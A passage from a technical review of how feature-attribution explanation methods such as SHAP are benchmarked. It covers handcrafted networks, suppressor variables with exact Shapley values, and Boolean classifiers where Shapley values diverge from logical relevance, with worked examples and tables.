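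For the linear function, FUSHAP had a mean squared error of 0.052, compared with 0.175 when using the complete site alone and 0.118 when filling in missing values with averages. Of that 0.118, 0.111 was bias, which more records would not remove. A more elaborate imputation method did no better, perhaps because the simulated features are independent and so can't be used to predict each other. The model is correct by design, so all these errors come from the data and the estimators. For real air-quality data from Beijing, the researchers had to explain trained models instead.

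### Handcrafted networks

When an explanation scores poorly, it can be hard to tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. He argues for taking the ground truth from trained models that are simple enough to read, such as a linear regression, rather than from the data generator. The coefficients then show what the model does, whether or not it learned the right relationship. He acknowledges that this approach also has limits. An obvious one is that a method may explain a linear regression well and a neural network badly.

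*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead builds its neural networks by hand. The paper cites the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for many different models predicting equally well. If two equally accurate models rely on different features, the generating function doesn't determine the correct attributions for either of them. Researchers can therefore be sure of the correct attributions only if they set the network's weights themselves. A trained model can depart from the intended answer, as when Chen, Janizek and colleagues' Lasso dropped some genes that affected the response.

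Each handcrafted network in the benchmark has one simple behavior, such as an interaction between two features. The expected attributions come from replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero, so they aren't always Shapley values. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. In the table below, the last column gives the trained network's prediction error. Each of the other cells gives the mean squared error of the attributions, first on the handcrafted network and then on the trained one.

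| Behavior | Integrated gradients | Kernel SHAP | Shapley value sampling | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Interaction | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.032 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.160 |
| A value of zero matters | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 1.100 |

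The last row supports the argument for handcrafted networks. All three methods gave the expected attributions for the handcrafted network, so their errors on the trained network probably reflect its poor predictions. Someone who had tested only the trained network might have blamed the methods.

Handcrafted networks also exposed a software bug. In a test where some features can't affect the predicted probabilities, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on the handcrafted network. Lee and colleagues found that the software library Captum applied a normalization step in the wrong place. When they corrected this, the error fell to zero. The faulty version had an error of only 0.002 on the trained network, so a test on that network alone would have missed the bug.

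But people almost always use explanation methods on trained models, so they need methods that work on those. In the table, Shapley value sampling was far better than integrated gradients for cancelling features on the handcrafted network, but the two were too close to separate on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the handcrafted network forces some gradients to zero, whereas training spreads the cancellation over many neurons. If so, the poor score for integrated gradients reflects how they built the network more than how the method performs on the networks people use. They accept that results on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones, and offer the trained versions partly for that reason.

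Handcrafted networks therefore seem better suited to finding faults in explanation methods than to choosing between them. To test Shapley estimators, researchers can instead use a trained network and compute its own Shapley values from the known distribution, as Olsen and colleagues did for their fitted models. This doesn't help with methods that aren't meant to estimate Shapley values.

### Scoring only the correct predictions

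Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, computes the true attributions from the generating function but excludes cases where the trained network was clearly wrong. The benchmark has 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score that depends on a few of the features, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. The true attribution of a feature is the slope of the noise-free score times the feature's distance from its mean. Katakam takes absolute values and rescales them to sum to one.

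AGOP-IxG, the paper's proposed method, starts from the network's slope for the case being explained. It multiplies this slope by a matrix that summarizes the slopes across the training data, keeping only the strongest directions. This suppresses slopes that are peculiar to one case. The table compares AGOP-IxG with the neural-network version of SHAP. The last two columns show the share of the attribution that went to features with no effect on any score.

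| Task | Cases scored out of 1,000 | Rank correlation, AGOP-IxG | Rank correlation, SHAP | Irrelevant share, AGOP-IxG | Irrelevant share, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 921 | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.066 | 0.160 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 851 | 0.516 | 0.511 | 0.244 | 0.409 |
| Interaction | 840 | 0.534 | 0.466 | 0.402 | 0.496 |

Katakam excluded the misclassified cases because the network may have used different features to reach a wrong answer, which would make the generating function the wrong standard. This is a reasonable compromise, but a correct answer doesn't show that the network used the right features. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data even though noise had changed some of the labels, so they must have memorized some of that noise, probably by using the irrelevant features. If they did, a faithful explanation should give those features some credit,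 and a method that gives them none gets a better score for a less accurate account of the network. When features are correlated, even a perfect model may need a feature that is unrelated to the outcome, known as a suppressor.

The definition of the truth also favors methods based on slopes. One of the scores contains $x_1^2$. At $x_1 = 1$, its slope times the distance from the mean is 2, but if the features are independent, the Shapley value of $x_1$ for that score is $1 - 1 = 0$. The test would therefore penalize SHAP for returning the correct Shapley value. On two real data sets, Katakam tested the methods by removing the features they ranked highest and retraining the network. All five methods in the paper performed almost equally, although that test measures importance across a whole data set, not for single predictions.

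The filter removes 8 per cent of the test cases in the linear task and 16 per cent in the interaction task. In practice, wrong predictions are often the ones that most need an explanation, for example when a bank rejects an applicant who would have repaid the loan. The benchmark's scores don't measure how well the methods explain wrong predictions.

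## Suppressor variables: exact values for a feature unrelated to the outcome

Suppressor variables improve a model's predictions even though they are unrelated to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model that also uses the patient's age can suppress this irrelevant variation. The exact Shapley value of a suppressor is usually not zero, so even a perfect estimator attributes importance to a feature with no association with the outcome.

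### The best weights for signal and noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze a generating process with only two features:

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2.$$

The class $Y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. $H_1$ and $H_2$ are Gaussian noise with mean 0, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$, and both are independent of the class. Feature 2 therefore has the same distribution in both classes, so it alone predicts the class no better than chance.

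A linear classifier computes a score from the two features and predicts the class from its sign. If feature 1 has weight 1 and feature 2 has weight $w$, the score is $Y + H_1 + wH_2$. The best $w$ minimizes the variance of the noise,

$$s_1^2 + 2wc\,s_1s_2 + w^2s_2^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = -c\,s_1/s_2$, so the best weights are proportional to $(1, -c\,s_1/s_2)$. The remaining noise has variance $s_1^2(1-c^2)$.

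With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about $(1, -1.01)$. The noise-only feature has a weight slightly larger in magnitude than that of the feature containing the signal. This weight is useful because subtracting the noise-only feature cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises the classifier's accuracy from 87 to 97 per cent.

### Exact values for one case

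Suppose a case belongs to class 1, and its noise happens to be −0.8 in feature 1 and −0.7 in feature 2. The classifier receives $x = (0.2, -0.7)$. Feature 1 alone is nearly ambiguous, but the low value of feature 2 suggests that noise has pulled feature 1 down. The score $f(x) = x_1 - 1.01x_2$ is 0.91, well inside class 1. The average score is 0, so the Shapley values divide 0.91 between the features:

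| Definition | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Conditional | 0.23 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

The marginal Shapley value of feature 2 is its weight times its value, $-(c\,s_1/s_2)\,x_2$. It is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated or $x_2$ is 0. Over all cases, the average absolute marginal value is 1.12 for feature 1 and 0.57 for feature 2, so a typical bar chart of feature importance would show the suppressor as about half as important as feature 1.

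Under the conditional definition, $v(\{2\})$ is exactly zero. The score equals the class plus the leftover noise, and the best weights make that leftover noise independent of feature 2. Knowing feature 2 alone therefore does not change the expected score. But Shapley's formula also counts what feature 2 adds once feature 1 is known, which gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(f(x) - v(\{1\})\bigr) = \frac{c\,s_1}{2s_2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x_1] - x_2\bigr).$$

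The expected value of feature 2 in this formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x_1] = \frac{c\,s_2}{s_1}\bigl(x_1 - \tanh(x_1/s_1^2)\bigr),$$

where the $\tanh$ term is the expected class given feature 1. In the example, the expected value is −0.03 and the actual value is −0.7, and the difference produces the credit of 0.34. The conditional Shapley value is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated or feature 2 has exactly its expected value given feature 1. Wilming and colleagues likewise find that $v(\{2\})$ is zero while the Shapley value generally is not.

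### Importance measured by R-squared

Wilming and colleagues also examine an older use of Shapley's formula, which divides a model's $R^2$ among the features. $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, so these values describe importance across the population rather than in one prediction. Their finding depends on how the analyst obtains $R^2$ for a coalition.

If the analyst trains a separate model for each coalition, feature 2 has a nonzero value whenever $c \neq 0$. With the numbers above and least-squares regressions, feature 1 alone explains 0.556 of the variance, feature 2 alone explains none, and both together explain 0.776. The Shapley value of feature 2 is half of that increase, or 0.110. Wilming and colleagues scale the weights to a fixed length instead of fitting them by least squares. Their formula gives a negative value, but that value is also nonzero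 when the noise is correlated.

If the analyst trains only the two-feature model and drops terms from it, feature 2's Shapley value is exactly zero. Feature 2's term alone predicts worse than the average outcome does, with an $R^2$ of −0.309. Adding that term to feature 1's term raises $R^2$ by 0.309, so the two contributions cancel.

| Value function | When feature 2 gets zero |
|---|---|
| Marginal, one prediction | $c = 0$ or $x_2 = 0$ |
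| Conditional, one prediction | $c = 0$ or $x_2 = \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x_1]$ |
| $R^2$, separate model for each coalition | $c = 0$ |
| $R^2$, one model for all coalitions | Always |

### Simulated images with suppressor pixels

The same research group had already tested the problem in 2021 on simulated data in which every statistical dependency was linear and known. The researchers knew which features were associated with the class, so they could count any importance assigned to other features as an error. Haufe and colleagues report that, in this and later studies, popular attribution methods consistently assigned importance to suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, count SHAP and LIME among the methods prone to this error and say it occurs because these methods largely ignore the structure of the training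 data.

A later benchmark, XAI-TRIS, extends the test to nonlinear problems. It has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing one or two Tetris-like shapes made of four blocks on a noisy background. In the simplest version, a T-shaped piece near the top left indicates one class and an L-shaped piece near the bottom right indicates the other. In a harder version, both pieces appear in every image and the class depends on the combination of their signs. The pixels inside the pieces count as important and all others as irrelevant.

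The noise is either independent across pixels or smoothed so that neighboring pixels share it. Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors, because a classifier can use them to estimate the noise inside a piece and subtract it. Correctly showing that the classifier uses these pixels worsens a method's score. The benchmark therefore measures whether an explanation finds the pixels associated with the class, which SHAP is not guaranteed to do.

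### The dispute over credit

Haufe and colleagues consider it misleading to credit feature 2, because people use explanations to learn about the outcome as well as the model. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, that a method give nonzero importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. Shapley values violate this requirement in the two-feature process under both the marginal and conditional definitions.

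The violation can mislead people who rely on Shapley values. A scientist looking for causes of a disease might spend years studying a gene that only helped the model correct a measurement. A doctor might reject a good model because it relies on a body part that the disease does not affect. A regulator who sees high importance for a protected attribute, such as sex, might conclude that a hiring model discriminates, although the model might be using the attribute to remove its influence from another feature. In the two-feature process, changing feature 2 would not change the class, so people can't use its Shapley value to decide what to change in the world.

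But the model does use feature 2. Shuffling its values among the cases would reduce accuracy from 97 to 81 per cent. An engineer who maintains the sensor that records feature 2 needs to know this, and an explanation that gave the feature a value of zero would hide it. Chen and colleagues consider marginal values the best choice for most applications of explainable AI, since the aim is usually to explain the model.

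Haufe and colleagues answer that it is unclear what "using a feature" means. Their example is $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $X_2$ is independent of $Y$. The model $x_1 + x_2$ recovers the outcome $Y$ perfectly, so its output is independent of $X_2$. Suppose $Y$ and $X_2$ both have mean zero. When $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, $X_1 = -1$, and the marginal Shapley values are −1 for the informative feature $X_1$ and 2 for the suppressor $X_2$. Overwriting the model's second input would change the output, but changing $X_2$ in the world would also change $X_1$, so the output would stay the same.

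The marginal values are still correct despite this ambiguity, because they describe only the effect of overwriting an input. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. Their objection is strongest when people read such a list as information about the outcome, as many do.

Conditional values also give credit to the suppressor in the two-feature process, so choosing them, as Chen and colleagues advise for learning about the data, does not solve this problem. A simple precaution is to report the conditional $v(\{2\})$ next to the Shapley value. A feature with a large Shapley value and a $v$ of zero in every case contributes only in combination with other features.

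That combination need not be suppression. Suppose the outcome is the product of two independent coin flips, each coded as −1 or 1. Neither flip alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. The statistical association property would require zero importance for both, which seems clearly wrong. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a product of coin flips to argue that testing features one at a time is not enough. The paper codes the flips as 0 and 1, which breaks the example because a flip of 0 then guarantees an outcome of 0. With −1 and 1 the argument works, and it shows that the property is too strict as a general requirement.

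### Methods that give suppressors no credit

One remedy is Pattern, a method for linear models that Haufe and other researchers proposed in 2014. It replaces each feature's weight with the feature's covariance with the model's output. For the score $x_1 - 1.01x_2$, this covariance is 1.288 for feature 1 and exactly zero for feature 2, because the best weights leave the score uncorrelated with feature 2.

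Gjølbye and colleagues extend it to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It starts from a linear approximation of the model around one case, which can come from LIME or Kernel SHAP. It then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output among similar training cases. Using this output instead of the true outcome keeps the explanation dependent on what the model has learned.

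They illustrate it with two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, whose product is positive in one class and negative in the other. The model's inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is independent noise. The ideal classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, so it needs the suppressor $x_3$ to remove the noise from the other two features. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, LIME, Kernel SHAP and plain gradients all gave $x_3$ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also consistently outperformed the other methods on XAI-TRIS. It needs enough training cases near the one it explains, which are hard to find when there are many features.

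Martin and Haufe instead change the Shapley value itself, using knowledge of what causes what. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a test for diabetes, and the measured blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast is unrelated to the disease. With a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 99 per cent after 20 grams of carbohydrate, 21 per cent after 60 grams and less than 0.1 per cent after 100 grams, because a large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes. The conditional Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective.

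The effect can also reverse the sign of the Shapley values for a feature that affects the outcome. In a second simulation, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and the features include two measures of blood sugar. The Shapley values of a high body mass index were mostly negative, although the feature on its own was positively associated with the disease. A high body mass index offers an explanation besides diabetes for a given blood sugar reading, much as breakfast did.

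Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley treats the other features as if someone had set their values instead of observing them. Setting a patient's glucose to 130 would break its connection with breakfast and with diabetes, so learning about breakfast would reveal nothing about the disease. Breakfast gets exactly zero, and body mass index gets a positive association with risk. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give breakfast negative credit in the same example, because they explain the output of a model that uses breakfast.

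The cc-Shapley values may not satisfy the efficiency axiom. They also require a correct causal graph and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. In simulations of 3,000 random linear systems, an algorithm recovered the graph from the data, but it relied on linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise. Analysts often can't assume either condition holds in real data.

### What a counterexample can refute

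Haufe and colleagues argue that simulated data with known answers can refute a method but only partly validate it, since no benchmark can cover every situation that occurs in practice. The two-feature process is a counterexample to the claim that a nonzero Shapley value always shows an association with the outcome, so no larger or more realistic simulation could restore that claim. The process is still consistent with the claim that marginal values describe how the model responds to its inputs, because feature 2 does affect the output.

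Passing a test on one simulated process is weaker evidence about a method than failing it. In the $R^2$ calculation with one model for all coalitions, feature 2 gets exactly zero, so someone who tested only this process might conclude that the method never credits suppressors. Martin and Haufe warn that the zero credit in the 2023 analysis holds only for the example studied and for a specific approximation. The result is somewhat more general for linear models fitted by least squares, because each feature's share of $R^2$ is proportional to its weight times its covariance with the outcome. Any feature uncorrelated with the outcome therefore gets zero, which is not guaranteed for a nonlinear model.

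## Boolean classifiers: exact values and logical relevance

A function of a few true-or-false inputs fits in a short table with one row for each combination of inputs. Exact Shapley values can be computed by averaging over the rows, so nothing has to be estimated. The table also shows which inputs are enough to determine the output, and a logical explanation lists only those inputs. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) set out to check how closely the SHAP package matches exact Shapley values, but also found that the exact values often credit features that a logical explanation leaves out. They concluded that the values themselves mislead people. As with suppressor variables, the dispute is about what a correctly computed value means.

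### Sufficient sets and the AND function

For a model $f$ and a case $x^*$, a set $S$ of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the output, whatever the other features are:

$$f(x) = f(x^*) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } x_S = x_S^*.$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

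The function $f = x_1$ AND $x_2$ returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, so its output at $(0, 1)$ is 0. The value $x_1 = 0$ guarantees this output, so $\{1\}$ is sufficient. The value $x_2 = 1$ does not, because the output would be 1 if $x_1$ were 1. The set $\{1,2\}$ is sufficient but not minimal, so $\{1\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set, and feature 2 is irrelevant because it is not in that set.

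For the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all combinations of inputs as equally likely. The value of a coalition is the average output over the rows that match the case on the known features:

| Coalition $S$ | Matching rows | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 1/4 |
| $\{1\}$ | (0,0), (0,1) | 0 |
| $\{2\}$ | (0,1), (1,1) | 1/2 |
| $\{1,2\}$ | (0,1) | 0 |

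Shapley's formula then gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(0 - \tfrac14\right) + \tfrac12\left(0 - \tfrac12\right) = -\tfrac38, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = \tfrac18.$$

The irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of 1/8. The inputs are independent, so its marginal and conditional values are equal, and choosing one over the other would not change this result.

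### How often the two accounts disagree

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) list seven kinds of mismatch and count them in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four true-or-false inputs.

| Mismatch within one prediction | Functions with at least one case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 |
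| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value while a relevant one has zero | 3.96% | 5,728 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value of all | 1.90% | 1,664 |
| An irrelevant and a relevant feature have values with the same sign | 55.03% | 109,632 |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one, with the same sign | 11.65% | 11,776 |

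The percentages overstate how common the worst mismatches are, because a function counts as affected if even one of its 16 predictions, one per combination of inputs, shows the mismatch. Out of 1,048,544 predictions, an irrelevant feature had the largest value in 1,664, or 0.16 per cent. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most about 10 per cent. With only two inputs, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value in 8 of the 14 non-constant functions but never outranks a relevant one.

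Most functions of four inputs also look nothing like a trained model, since the count includes every possible way of filling in the output column. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore tested decision trees trained on six public data sets. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3 to 59 per cent of predictions, depending on the data set. These data sets are artificial logic problems, so the range may not carry over to data such as medical records.

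A relevant feature can get a Shapley value of exactly zero when its contributions cancel. In an example from their first paper, $x_1$ determines whether the model returns $x_2$ or $x_3$. At $(1,1,1)$, the minimal sufficient sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, so $x_1$ is relevant. If only $x_2$ is known, learning $x_1$ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, because the model then returns $x_2$, which is 1. If only $x_3$ is known, learning $x_1$ lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, because the output no longer depends on $x_3$. These two changes cancel, and the other contributions of $x_1$ are zero, so its Shapley value is zero.

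Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a four-input function in which one relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0, while the irrelevant feature has 0.083. The other two relevant features have values of −0.125 and −0.333.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such examples exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the type of mismatch. The proof doesn't show how common they are among large functions.

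### An irrelevant feature with the largest value

The severe example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* is a decision tree with four inputs. It outputs 1 if and only if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. The case considered is $(0,0,0,0)$, where the output is 0.

If $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all 0, the output is 0 whatever $x_1$ is, so $\{2,3,4\}$ is sufficient. Leaving any of the three free allows an output of 1, so this is the only minimal sufficient set and feature 1 is irrelevant.

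The other three features are interchangeable, so $v(S)$ depends only on how many of them are known and on whether $x_1$ is known.

| Known among $x_2, x_3, x_4$ | $v$ without $x_1$ | $v$ with $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four players, Shapley's formula gives each row a total weight of 1/4, so $\phi_1 = 11/64 \approx 0.172$. The four values must add up to $0 - 3/16$, which leaves $-23/192 \approx -0.120$ for each of the other three features. The irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value.

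The signs of the values affect how serious this is. The positive value reflects that $x_1 = 0$ is necessary for an output of 1, and the negative values reflect three inputs that together prevented that output. Someone who read the signs would get a reasonable account of the rule. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because feature 1 plays no part in either fixing the output at 0 or changing it. That is true for this one case if the other inputs stay the same, but feature 1 does matter to the model as a whole, which can never return 1 when $x_1$ is 1.

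### The comparison with the SHAP package

The first comparison in this line of work used the same six data sets. Huang and Marques-Silva trained a decision tree on each, allowing a feature to appear only once on any path. They converted the trees into logical circuits, for which fast algorithms can compute exact Shapley values. They gave the SHAP package uniformly sampled inputs so that it used the same distribution as the exact calculation, and explained all 3,200 possible inputs.

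The SHAP package never reproduced the exact values, so the comparison used the order of the features instead, counting the pairs that SHAP ordered incorrectly. SHAP got the whole order right for 113 inputs (3.5 per cent) and got more than four pairs wrong for 71 per cent of inputs.

The published counts don't support Marques-Silva and Huang's later claim that these results suggest "little to no correlation" between SHAP's output and the exact values. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a random order would get 22.5 of them wrong on average. On the two data sets with ten features, SHAP got at most 12 wrong for 96 per cent of inputs. That corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of at least 0.47. Requiring a perfect order is also harsh for logical functions, because several features often have nearly equal exact values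 and a small sampling error can swap them. The experiment is still good evidence that SHAP's rankings contained errors.

### Regression and continuous models

Critics could dismiss the Boolean examples as artificial, or object that averaging class labels treats them as numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, responded with regression models, whose outputs are numbers to begin with. An overview from April 2026, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, brings these results together. Its smallest regression model has two binary features:

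| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $(1,1)$ the output is 1, and $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees it. The coalition values are $v(\emptyset) = 0.75$, $v(\{1\}) = 1$, $v(\{2\}) = 1.25$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. So

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

In the general version of the model, the first two outputs are $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, and the Shapley values at $(1,1)$ are 0 for the relevant feature and $\alpha$ for the irrelevant one. The irrelevant feature's Shapley value can therefore be made arbitrarily large by increasing $\alpha$.

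Létoffé and colleagues then built a continuous version with two features that take any value between 0 and 2. It is Lipschitz continuous, meaning the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. At $(1,1)$, $x_1 = 1$ still fixes the output at 1, and with $\alpha = 1/4$ and uniform features the coalition values are the same as above. They also argue that the problem can occur in models that are differentiable any number of times.

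These models answer the objection about class labels, but they answer the charge of artificiality less convincingly because Létoffé and colleagues designed them to produce the mismatch. Relevance is also less clear-cut for numerical outputs, because the analyst must choose a tolerance $\delta$ and count a set of features as sufficient if fixing them keeps the output within $\delta$ of the prediction. Whether a feature is relevant can therefore depend on the tolerance.

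### What a nonzero value does mean

In the AND example, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2. This increase occurs in one of the two orders, so the Shapley value is half of it, or 1/8. That value correctly measures the feature's effect on the expected output, which is different from sufficiency.

Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant has enough income ($x_1$) and no past default ($x_2$), and refuses an applicant with no past default but too little income. The Shapley values show the clean record counting in the applicant's favour and the low income counting more strongly against them. The minimal sufficient set contains only income. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs that set, but the Shapley values are not false, and many applicants would find it odd to hear that their clean record had no bearing on the decision.

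Marques-Silva and Huang point out that Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, early advocates of Shapley explanations, made a stronger claim in 2010, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. But the dummy axiom behind that claim doesn't cover $x_2$, because $x_2$ adds 1/4 to the value of the empty coalition.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, show more generally that "irrelevant" has several meanings, which coincide only under certain conditions. It can mean that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, adds no information beyond the other features, leaves the model's output unchanged, or has no causal effect. By their definitions, $x_2$ is relevant to the AND function as a whole and is associated with its output, although flipping it at $(0,1)$ does not change the output. They advise benchmarking methods together only if they target the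 same notion of irrelevance. The Boolean test goes against this advice if its aim is to find errors in Shapley values. It does fairly test whether people can use those values to identify which features settle a prediction, and it shows that they can't do so reliably.

The defence is weaker for relevant features whose Shapley value is zero. In the regression example, $x_1$ alone determines the output, but its contributions of 0.25 and −0.25 cancel when Shapley's formula averages them. The zero is correct as an average, but it would be wrong to conclude that $x_1$ doesn't matter, under almost any definition of "matter".

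The results also depend on the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs of the AND function are independent and equal 1 with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the value of $x_2$ at $(0,1)$ is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,p_1(1 - p_2).$$

With $p_1 = 0.5$, it falls from 0.125 to 0.025 as $p_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because learning that $x_2 = 1$ then adds little information. In the severe example, if the other inputs are still fair coin flips, feature 1 has the largest value only when $x_1$ is 0 in less than about 65 per cent of cases. Logical relevance stays the same in both examples as long as every combination of inputs remains possible. The published percentages therefore describe uniform inputs, which real data rarely resemble.

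The critics considered the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist. A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (October 2023), treats the number of counterexamples as a sufficient answer. It isn't, because the counterexamples all use the same value function, and the critics later found a different value function that removes them. Another defence, which Létoffé and colleagues quote from work by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, is that SHAP has contributed to many discoveries and that its founding paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigor.

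### Repaired value functions

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. A year later, their group located the fault in the value function alone. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula but sets $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ is sufficient for the prediction and $v(S) = 0$ if it is not. This changes the examples as follows:

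| Example | Values from expected outputs | Values from sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| AND at (0,1) | −3/8, 1/8 | 1, 0 |
| $x_1$ chooses between $x_2$ and $x_3$, at (1,1,1) | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Four-input tree at (0,0,0,0) | 0.172, −0.120, −0.120, −0.120 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Regression model at (1,1) | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0 |

The second example is now the glove game, with $x_2$ as the only left-hand glove. Under the new value function, a feature has a Shapley value of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The function also works for classes with no numerical order, such as types of disease, and renumbering the classes doesn't change the result.

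The repair discards a lot of information. The values are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, and they always add up to 1, however far the prediction is from the average. A coalition that leaves the output unchanged in 99 per cent of cases has a value of 0. With a small tolerance, each feature gets 1/2 in both $2x_1 + x_2$ and $100x_1 + x_2$, because only the two features together are sufficient. The old value function is more informative for models like these.

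Other proposals replace the usual form of Shapley values. In their first paper, Huang and Marques-Silva suggested ranking features by how often they appear in minimal sufficient sets, with more weight on small sets. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) connects such scores to power indices, which political scientists use to measure each voter's influence. Features correspond to voters, and sufficient sets correspond to winning coalitions. These scores also assign zero to irrelevant features, but listing all the minimal sets can be impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

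Sufficiency is also hard to compute. For the circuits in the SHAP comparison, exact values based on expected outputs are fast to calculate, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. The group's tool, nuSHAP, avoids this problem for complex models by checking sufficiency only on a sample of rows. It then averages contributions over random feature orders. If the sample is the training data, sufficiency can be too easy to achieve. For example, if nobody else in the data has a person's exact height, height alone counts as sufficient for that person's prediction.

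Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular data sets and a set of handwritten digits, giving both tools the same samples. They scored agreement between the top five features from 0 to 1, with most weight on the first few places. The average ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a data set on iris flowers, and they concluded that there is essentially no correlation between the tools. That conclusion is too strong for some of the data sets. On one with six features, the average was about 0.7, whereas two random orders would score about 0.3. Where agreement was low, the tools' different value functions could explain it even if both tools had computed their own values perfectly.
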